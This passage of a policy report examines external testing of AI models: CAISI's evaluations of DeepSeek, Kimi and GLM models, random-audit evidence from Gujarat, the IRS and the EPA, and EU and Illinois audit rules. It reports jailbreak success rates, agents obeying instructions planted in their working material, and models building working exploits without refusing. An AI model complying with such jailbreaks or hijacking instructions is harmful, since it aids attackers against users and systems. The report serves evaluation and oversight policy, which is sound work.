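Downloadable models are easier to test than online services, because the tester can run them on computers it controls and the developer cannot see or interrupt the work. CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models this way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, ran the model on rented cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check its setup.

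| Models | Published | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older |
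| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the leading US models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The widest gaps in capability were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the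 American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

The Kimi K2 evaluation shows how much results can depend on the language of a tester's questions. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often its answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. A tester working only in English would have concluded that the model had little censorship.

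Later results were less one-sided. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it. But it never refused in ten tasks that required building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

### The tester's choice of target

When the tester chooses which models to test, instead of the developer, that choice can produce a different selection effect. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Since September 2025, all the evaluations of particular models in NIST's list of CAISI news have been of Chinese models. CAISI has also tested American models, including unreleased ones, but most of those results remain private. A reader who counted the weaknesses in its published evaluations would therefore find them mainly in Chinese models, even if American models had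 just as many.

The centre also has a declared interest in the outcome. NIST says the centre's mission includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

The American models in the DeepSeek evaluation were also a non-random sample. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which volunteer for government tests and may well have stronger safeguards than other American developers. The 8% figure is therefore not good evidence about models from xAI or Meta.

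Even for the models it covers, the comparison of safeguards applies to some users better than others. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their customers get, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded files, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek might add to their own online services. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services could have given different results. Its figures are right for someone who downloads the model, including an attacker, but may understate the safeguards for someone who uses Z.ai's website.

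CAISI chose which models to test, but several features of its work suggest that it did not distort the results. It committed to its main set of benchmarks before seeing how DeepSeek V4 did on them. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used Z.ai's own instructions to the model, which raised the scores by 5–10%. It also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

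Other testers can also check the results, because they can download the same models. GLM-5.3 has had at least four outside testers with different interests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They also cite CAISI's conclusion that no open-weight model was better at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for any openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found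 GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of developing attack code as the previous model.

Anthropic's test deserves some suspicion because Anthropic is a rival that chose the attacks and had reason to want its own models to withstand them. But CAISI and Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model, so that finding does not depend on Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check a private evaluation of a closed model this way.

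### Accurate scores on favourable tests

Independent tests can also show whether developers report their own results honestly. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight companies.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
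| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

The reported score was higher than Epoch AI's own in six of the eight cases, but only by 0.7 points on average across all eight, and none of the differences was statistically significant. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.) Epoch AI's own scores have standard errors of two to three points, so the comparison could detect an exaggeration in any one model only if it was roughly four to six points or more. It rules out large exaggerations in these scores, but not a small, consistent advantage from favourable settings.

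Reproducing a reported score checks only that one test, and a company can report every score accurately while leaving out the tests on which it did badly. For example, CAISI (2026) reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek had reported for DeepSeek V4. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

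CAISI's scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where the difference comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests. The omission may not have been deliberate, because CAISI built the program-rewriting test itself and does not publish the tasks. The model's training data may also have included public test questions. Either way, a reader who relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks would have underestimated the model's lag behind the frontier by about six months.

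Some developers report nothing on an important subject. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, and CAISI tested all three. CAISI's evaluation therefore added more to public knowledge than rechecking Z.ai's published scores would have.

An accurate score on one test is also little reassurance about how a company has presented its model elsewhere. Meta's science score for Llama 4 Maverick was close to the one Epoch AI measured, but Meta used a customized version of the model in Chatbot Arena.

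### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. They call such assessments "valuable but insufficient". For example, testing without consent provides no information about internal deployment.

Testing without consent also comes too late to influence the launch. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after Z.ai had released the model. Attackers could download it throughout that month, and Z.ai could not have recalled the copies, whatever CAISI found. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing it, to test and strengthen its safety controls. That delay was the best opportunity for outsiders to find weaknesses, but Z.ai decided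 who had the weights in those two weeks. Fasano and colleagues' results, published a month after the weights came out, suggest that whatever Z.ai did during the delay was not enough.

Evaluators who test a model before its weights are public must also work with whatever access is available. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the planned release of its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. In a separate simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

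Outsiders usually can't test a closed model without its filters, so they can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the filters are blocking it. CAISI could compare hacking abilities fairly only because it had American models with some safeguards switched off. Even its evaluations of Chinese models therefore depended partly on the cooperation of American developers.

Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone can retrain them to stop refusing. The AI Security Institute points out that the original developer cannot change or withdraw a model once others have downloaded it, which makes such models useful for research but also makes any danger permanent. An online service, by contrast, may change the day after a test or disappear. After IBM closed its face recognition service in 2020, nobody could repeat the audit on it.

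### Rules against testing, and a safe harbour

Companies can also discourage outside tests through their terms of service. Raji and Buolamwini note that auditors who use a product in ways its maker did not intend risk breaking these terms, and even the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law. The face software audits kept this risk low by using each service as a paying customer would, to classify photographs. Someone testing a chatbot's safeguards can't do the same, because the test involves trying to make the model do what its developer forbids. The researcher's activity looks much like a criminal's to the company's monitoring systems, so the company may close the researcher's account.

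This produces a selection effect in who runs tests and which findings they share. Researchers who depend on access to a company's models for their other work have the most to lose from a test that could embarrass the company, so some may avoid running it or keep the result to themselves. Nobody can count the tests avoided for this reason.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies adopt a practice from software security, where many companies invite outsiders to report flaws and pay them for it. The AI companies' programmes would cover a broad range of flaws and offer researchers a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against those who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The paper also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing the reports on, because a jailbreak that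 works on one company's model often works on others.

A legal promise alone would not stop a company from suspending an account, so researchers have also called for a technical safe harbour, under which good-faith testers keep their access. The company would still have to distinguish these testers from people who claim to be researchers but want help with an attack. Brundage and colleagues accept this concern and recommend protecting only auditors who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

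If the company decides which researchers qualify, it can admit friendly testers and turn away critical ones, and so regain some of the control that testing without consent was meant to remove. An independent body such as a university could approve researchers instead, though companies would have to trust its judgement.

These obstacles do not protect a developer whose model anyone can download, because the developer has no tester's account to suspend and cannot see the test. Chinese companies that publish their weights have therefore opened themselves to closer public scrutiny than a company that keeps its best model closed. If they lose customers because of bad results from such tests, they will have a reason to stop publishing the weights.

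## Random assignment: factory audits in Gujarat and random tax audits

Testing without consent takes choices away from the developer, but the tester still chooses its targets, which can also skew the results. A lottery removes this discretion from both parties. Regulators have used lotteries to assign inspectors and select cases, and the best evidence on the effects of doing this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

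### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Since 1996, a court ruling has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler smoke. The ruling included safeguards. For instance, an auditor may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

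Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. It randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

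| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A common pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that the auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats |

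Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within two weeks of the auditor's visit and at the same points in the plant. Late in the second year, they did the same at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### False reports and real pollution

Under the old rules, auditors mostly reported that plants were just within the limits. For dust in boiler smoke, they reported 93% of plants within the limit, including 73% between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat measurements, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

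The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Auditors still put 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them by lottery than at the plants that had hired them, so more honest auditors signing up for the new scheme cannot explain the improvement.

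Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations, so honest reports put the dirtiest plants at the most risk. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit.

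The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, because a few plants under the old rules had very high readings. The researchers think those readings were genuine, since the plants had a history of violations.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the lottery from the effects of the fee, the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy. Testing each change separately would have required more plants than the two regions had.

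Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts of the reform would work alone. Plants that still chose their auditors could look for lenient ones even if the fees came from a common pool. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to cover the measurements would still have a reason to invent them. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no extra work.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when auditors began receiving extra pay for accuracy. This suggests that the pay made auditors more honest, but it was not randomly assigned, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

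Evidence from China suggests that those being monitored can still influence a monitor assigned to them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies cities whose air monitoring stations were run by firms assigned regardless of the cities' characteristics. Some cities later signed other contracts with their assigned firm, and measured air pollution dropped around the time of signing. The cities were probably buying favourable readings. A lottery for AI evaluators would therefore need to ban other business between an evaluator and the developer it is assigned to.

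The Gujarat lottery also did not change who took part. Around 30% of plants filed no audit, with no significant difference between the two groups, although the regulator could close a plant for this. The fall in pollution is smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among only the plants that filed, which suggests that the dirtiest plants under the old rules were among those that stayed out. The researchers avoided this selection effect by trying to measure pollution at every plant, including those that hadn't filed. Assigning an AI developer's evaluator at random would likewise prevent the developer from choosing its tester but leave it free to avoid the test.

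### Tax returns drawn at random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concentrates its ordinary audits on returns that look suspicious, so those audits cannot show how honest taxpayers are in general. To measure that, it also audits a random sample. It sorts returns into groups, for instance by reported income and self-employment, and draws some at random from each.

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the results of the random audits. The IRS estimated that about 85% of the tax owed for 2014 to 2016 was paid voluntarily and on time, leaving a gap of $496 billion a year. The audits also show that sorting people by what they report about themselves would be misleading. Of an estimated 1.9 million taxpayers who reported losses or no income, about 37% actually had a positive income, and some had a large one.

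Random selection makes the sample representative, but examiners can still miss unreported income. Examiners differ in skill, so the IRS estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in each case. This raises its estimate of the tax lost to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, which implies examiners miss nearly half of it. The adjustment may be too large or too small, and GAO criticizes the IRS for not investigating why examiners miss so much. Selecting AI models at random would likewise not help evaluators find abilities that their tests miss.

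Random audits are also slow and expensive. The IRS reduced its sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 in recent years, and it still based its projection for 2022 largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. A survey of AI models would be useless after a delay that long.

To get more from a smaller sample, the IRS now splits it in two. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns in a way that gave every return some chance of selection, and used AI models to pick another 2,500 that were likely to contain large errors. The IRS can use the first group to estimate noncompliance among all taxpayers, while the second is better for finding unpaid tax.

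### Cleaner air on test days

When a tester announces its dates in advance, people can behave well on those dates and worse on others. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep particle pollution below national limits, but it lets many monitoring sites take measurements only one day in six, which roughly halves the cost of a site. It publishes each year's dates beforehand. A random schedule would have been harder to administer.

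*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare particles in the air around 1,193 of these sites on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off. Pollution was 1.6% higher when they were off. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, so the gaming happened mainly when a county was at risk of breaking the rules.

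The monitoring schedule is the most likely cause of the gap, since few other things follow a six-day cycle. The gap was absent at sites that measured every day, and it disappeared at one-in-six-day sites after they closed. Local governments seem to have contributed. On days when the monitors were on, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and save energy.

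More frequent testing shrank the gap even though the dates were still public. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites too.

Whoever runs a monitor can also switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer that hosts an external test on its own computers could likewise report a technical fault at a convenient moment, so evaluators should record every cancelled session.

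### Drawing the evaluator

AI developers choose their own evaluators, and audited companies also hired their auditors directly in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of.

A scheme on the Gujarat model would have developers pay into a common fund. An independent body would pick an evaluator at random from a list of qualified ones, pay it a fixed fee, and have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeat tests should be more informative for AI than for factories, because a plant's emissions can change between two visits, whereas a developer can keep a frozen copy of the model for both evaluators to test.

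Evaluators would have to be drawn from groups qualified in the subject being tested, because a group that tests for deception may know little about viruses. Long assignments may also be better than a new draw for every model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and this would suit an evaluator such as METR when it examines a company's internal systems. But if only two or three groups are qualified in a subject, a developer can build close relationships with all of them, and random assignment will achieve little.

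### Drawing the date

Developers know when a pre-release test will happen, so their safeguards may be at their best during it. Unannounced tests after release would show whether the safeguards stay that way.

Suppose a developer weakens its safeguards in three months of the year, perhaps to save money or because customers complain about refusals, and an evaluator tests in four months. If the dates are public, the developer can avoid all four. If the evaluator draws them at random and keeps them secret, the chance that at least one test falls in a weak month is

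$$1-\frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}}=1-\frac{126}{495}\approx 75\%$$

The fraction is the chance that all four tests fall in the nine good months.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this kind of gaming for AI regulation. A company reports a figure about its system in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of the figures against the true values. One simulated company exaggerates by five percentage points, but only in rounds it knows the auditor will skip. When this company knew the audit dates, the audits found no discrepancies, even if the auditor had drawn the dates at random. The audits found discrepancies once the auditor kept the randomly drawn dates private.

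Burnat and Davidson did not fit their simulation to data from real companies, so it tests the logic of secret dates but not how honest companies are. In the simulation, a company can still hide an exaggeration from the auditor by reporting on fewer cases, even when dates are secret. The auditor allows for chance variation, so it tolerates larger errors when a report covers fewer cases. If a company reports a rate of 40%, the auditor's rule allows an error of about three percentage points with 1,000 cases but nearly ten with 100. A five-point exaggeration would therefore pass if the company reported on only 100 cases. Burnat and Davidson tested a minimum number of cases as a remedy.

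Keeping test dates secret works only if the developer cannot recognize the tester. An evaluator can test a product on sale through ordinary customer accounts, but the developer must grant access to an internal model, so the evaluator can at best give short notice.

### Drawing the version

Developers often run several versions of a model at once. In an invented example, 70% of requests go to a version that gives harmful answers to 2% of test questions, 25% go to one with a rate of 4%, and 5% go to an old version with a rate of 20%. A developer that submits only its main version gets a score of 2%. The rate across all requests is

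$$0.70\times 2\%+0.25\times 4\%+0.05\times 20\%=3.4\%$$

An evaluator can estimate this by sending each test question to a version drawn at random in proportion to its traffic. Drawing one version for the whole test would also give an unbiased estimate, but it would usually miss the old version. Recording which version gave each answer would show which one has the problem.

This method prevents the kind of substitution seen with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, because the developer no longer chooses which version the evaluator sees. It requires a complete list of the versions in use and how much traffic each gets. Only the developer has this list, so an evaluator would need to check it against the company's usage records.

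### Following up the systems that stayed out

Random follow-up deals with the choice of whether to enter. In the earlier example of 100 systems, 60 volunteered and 54 of them passed, so the pass rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Now the tester draws ten of the 40 absent systems at random and tests them. If five pass, the best estimate for the 40 is 50%, and the estimate for the whole field is

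$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.5=0.74$$

The volunteers add no sampling error, because the tester has results for all 60. The only uncertainty from sampling is about the 40, which make up 0.4 of the field. The standard error is

$$0.4\times\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{10}{40}\right)\times\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{10-1}}\approx 0.058$$

or about six percentage points. The first bracket reduces the error because the tester has already examined a quarter of the absent systems. If it examined all 40, the bracket would be zero.

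The table assumes that half of the systems in the follow-up pass, whatever its size. The last column gives the range of possible pass rates if the tester had not drawn those systems at random and so could assume nothing about the rest.

| Absent systems tested | Estimate for all 100 | 95% confidence interval | Range without random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 63% to 85% | 59% to 89% |
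| 20 | 74% | 68% to 80% | 64% to 84% |
| 30 | 74% | 70% to 78% | 69% to 79% |
| 40 | 74% | Exact | Exact |

In a field this small, random selection narrows the range only moderately. It mainly gives the tester a good reason to prefer 74% to any other figure in the range. In a large field, it reduces uncertainty much more. If developers withheld 4,000 of 10,000 systems, testing 100 of those at random would give a standard error of about two points, while testing 100 chosen for convenience would leave a range 39 points wide.

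The method fails if developers can also refuse when their systems are drawn for the follow-up. Suppose the developers of three of the ten systems refuse, and five of the other seven systems pass. Ignoring the refusals gives an estimated pass rate of 83% for the whole field. But the right estimate is 74% if all three would have failed and 86% if all three would have passed. This uncertainty is in addition to the sampling error. A follow-up of five systems with complete results is better than one of ten with three missing.

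A tester could start randomly auditing products on sale now. It could pick ten at random from the 27 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that had no documented third-party testing, buy access to them, and publish all ten results without asking anyone's permission.

### When to test everyone

Sampling is a poor way to study frontier developers because there are so few of them. In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, only five companies named no external tester. Testing a random two of them would save three evaluations but leave a large sampling error, so it would be better to test all five.

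An average is also the wrong thing to measure if one dangerous model could do great harm. If one of the 40 absent systems is dangerous, a random follow-up of ten has only a 25% chance of including it. Finding no dangerous systems in the ten tests would not be very reassuring either, because even if nine of the 40 were dangerous, there would be about a 5% chance of drawing ten safe ones.

Testing every system is therefore better when there are few of them, when they differ greatly, or when missing a single bad one would do serious harm. Sampling is better when there are hundreds of similar products, or when the aim is to assess a whole market. It is also the only practical way to cover dates, versions and individual requests, since nobody can test a model every day with every possible question.

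The IRS's split sample suggests a way to combine targeted and random testing for AI. Evaluators would test every model above some level of capability and a random sample of those below it. If they found dangerous abilities in the random sample, they would know that they had set the cut-off too high.

### Scarce evaluators and the power to insist

Qualified evaluators are already short of time. Random follow-up would add to their work, but much less than testing every system would. Assigning evaluators by lottery could waste scarce skill by sending the best hacking experts to the weakest models, so the lottery should account for each job's difficulty.

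Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Better pay might also bring in more evaluators. Under the new rules in Gujarat, auditors offered to do more audits than there were plants to assign. But Gujarat already had dozens of certified audit firms, and higher fees cannot quickly produce people who know how to test whether a frontier model would help with biological weapons.

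Random assignment relied on legal power both in Gujarat and at the IRS. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant for not submitting an audit, and American taxpayers cannot opt out of the random sample.

Without such power, an evaluator could ask AI developers to agree in advance to accept any evaluator, date or model version chosen by lottery. This would remove selection effects within the group that signed up, but careful companies would probably be the most likely to sign up. A developer could also leave when it expected a bad result. Some large customers could make participation a condition of their contracts, as many buyers of face recognition software do with NIST's test. An evaluator would need a law to make an unwilling company submit an unreleased model.

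## Legal duties to be tested: Europe, the US states and Washington

By December 2026, rules in the European Union and Illinois called for outsiders to examine frontier models or the companies that build them. Six American companies had also promised the White House they would hire auditors. The developer picks the evaluator under all three arrangements, but they differ in what the evaluator examines, what the public learns and what happens if a developer refuses.

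| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Illinois law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most advanced models on the EU market, if they signed the Code | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million a year | The six companies that signed |
| What the evaluator examines | The model | Whether the developer followed the law and its own safety plan | The developer's internal controls |
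| When | Before the model goes on the market | Every year from 2028 | No date for finishing |
| Who sees the result | The Commission; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Cost of refusing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No legal penalty |

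### The European duty to use outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their advanced capabilities could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, but the provider may do all of this itself.

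The duty to use external evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can either sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or decline and show compliance another way. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the final text kept the external evaluation requirement despite earlier discussions about removing it.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to assess at least four risks before they put a model on the market: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model for these risks.

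On paper, evaluators get better terms than most testers have had so far. They should be able to use the model version with the fewest safeguards when a test calls for it. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is longer than any tester had with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to prepare the next model for the same test.

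The Code requires "adequate" access but does not define what that means for a given model. Charnock and colleagues interpret it to suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access would suit a significant jump in capability and white-box access a step change. For now, the developer makes the first judgement about what access is adequate.

### Two ways out of the Code's duty

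A signatory can skip the external evaluation if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The signatory runs these benchmarks itself and may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.

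This exception saves testers from repeating their work on near-identical models, but it could also let a series of small changes avoid outside testing. Suppose each version scores one point higher than the last on a hacking benchmark, and the developer considers one point minor. If each version can serve as the reference for the next, the score can rise by ten points over ten versions without any of them needing an outside test.

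The Code limits this by requiring the reference model to have been on the market before July 2025 or to have completed the full risk assessment. But a model from before July 2025 may never have had an external evaluation, and the wording does not clearly rule out a later model whose developer skipped external evaluation under the same exception.

The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then take the missing evaluation into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface had recommended nearly the same rule while the field was young, and also that the Commission's AI Office accredit evaluators.

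Some companies will genuinely fail to find an evaluator. METR, for example, declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 partly because it lacked staff. But a company could also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, such as a low fee or a ban on publishing. The exception would be harder to abuse if the AI Office published each failed call for evaluators along with its terms.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

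Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to a copy of the Commission's page hosted on the site AI for Less Suffering. That chapter requires external evaluation, so the duty still applied to xAI.

Whether a developer signed the Code has been a poor predictor of whether it names its external testers. Meta, which was not bound by the Code, listed eight outside firms for Muse Spark. The French company Mistral signed, but the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of external testing for Mistral Large 3. Mistral may have used one of the exceptions, judged that the model fell outside the rules, reported its tests only to the Commission, or failed to comply. Outsiders cannot tell which, because signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office and must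 publish a summary only as far as it helps assess or reduce the risks.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, even if the provider has refused to sign the code of practice. It can do this when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. When the Commission uses this power, the developer no longer chooses whether the model is tested or who tests it.

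The Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to tell how often the Commission will test models itself, or how it will treat companies that use the exceptions.

The Commission can compel companies to cooperate, but it may not have enough people to do much testing. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged it in 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They pointed to UK AISI, which had recruited from leading AI companies by hiring quickly and paying salaries that were unusually high for government. Britain therefore has experienced testers, but they cannot compel a company to cooperate.

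### The yearly audit in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

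The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly outside audits of companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, mainly incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, including the plan.

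The auditor does not have to test any model. The plan must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of such testing. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards."

For example, suppose one developer promises to give outside testers four weeks with every new model and does so for nine models out of ten. Another promises only to consider outside testing case by case, and never arranges any. The auditor would have to report a deviation by the first company but might find none by the second. Since breaking its own plan can also bring a fine, a company has a reason to promise less. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and can recommend improvements, so a careful reader of the audit might still notice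 the difference.

The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. This is more than most developers now disclose about external evaluations, and it applies to unfavorable reports as well as favorable ones.

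Only the Illinois attorney general can sue a company that refuses an audit. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. If an audit costs more than that, refusing it once could be cheaper. The European maximum for a company with €10 billion in sales would be €300 million. The Illinois fines therefore work mainly through publicity, which matters more to companies with large corporate customers.

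The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, that it passed the Illinois House unanimously, and that only five senators voted against it. Both companies already use external evaluators, so the duty would burden them less than it would a rival that doesn't.

### California and New York: a duty to disclose

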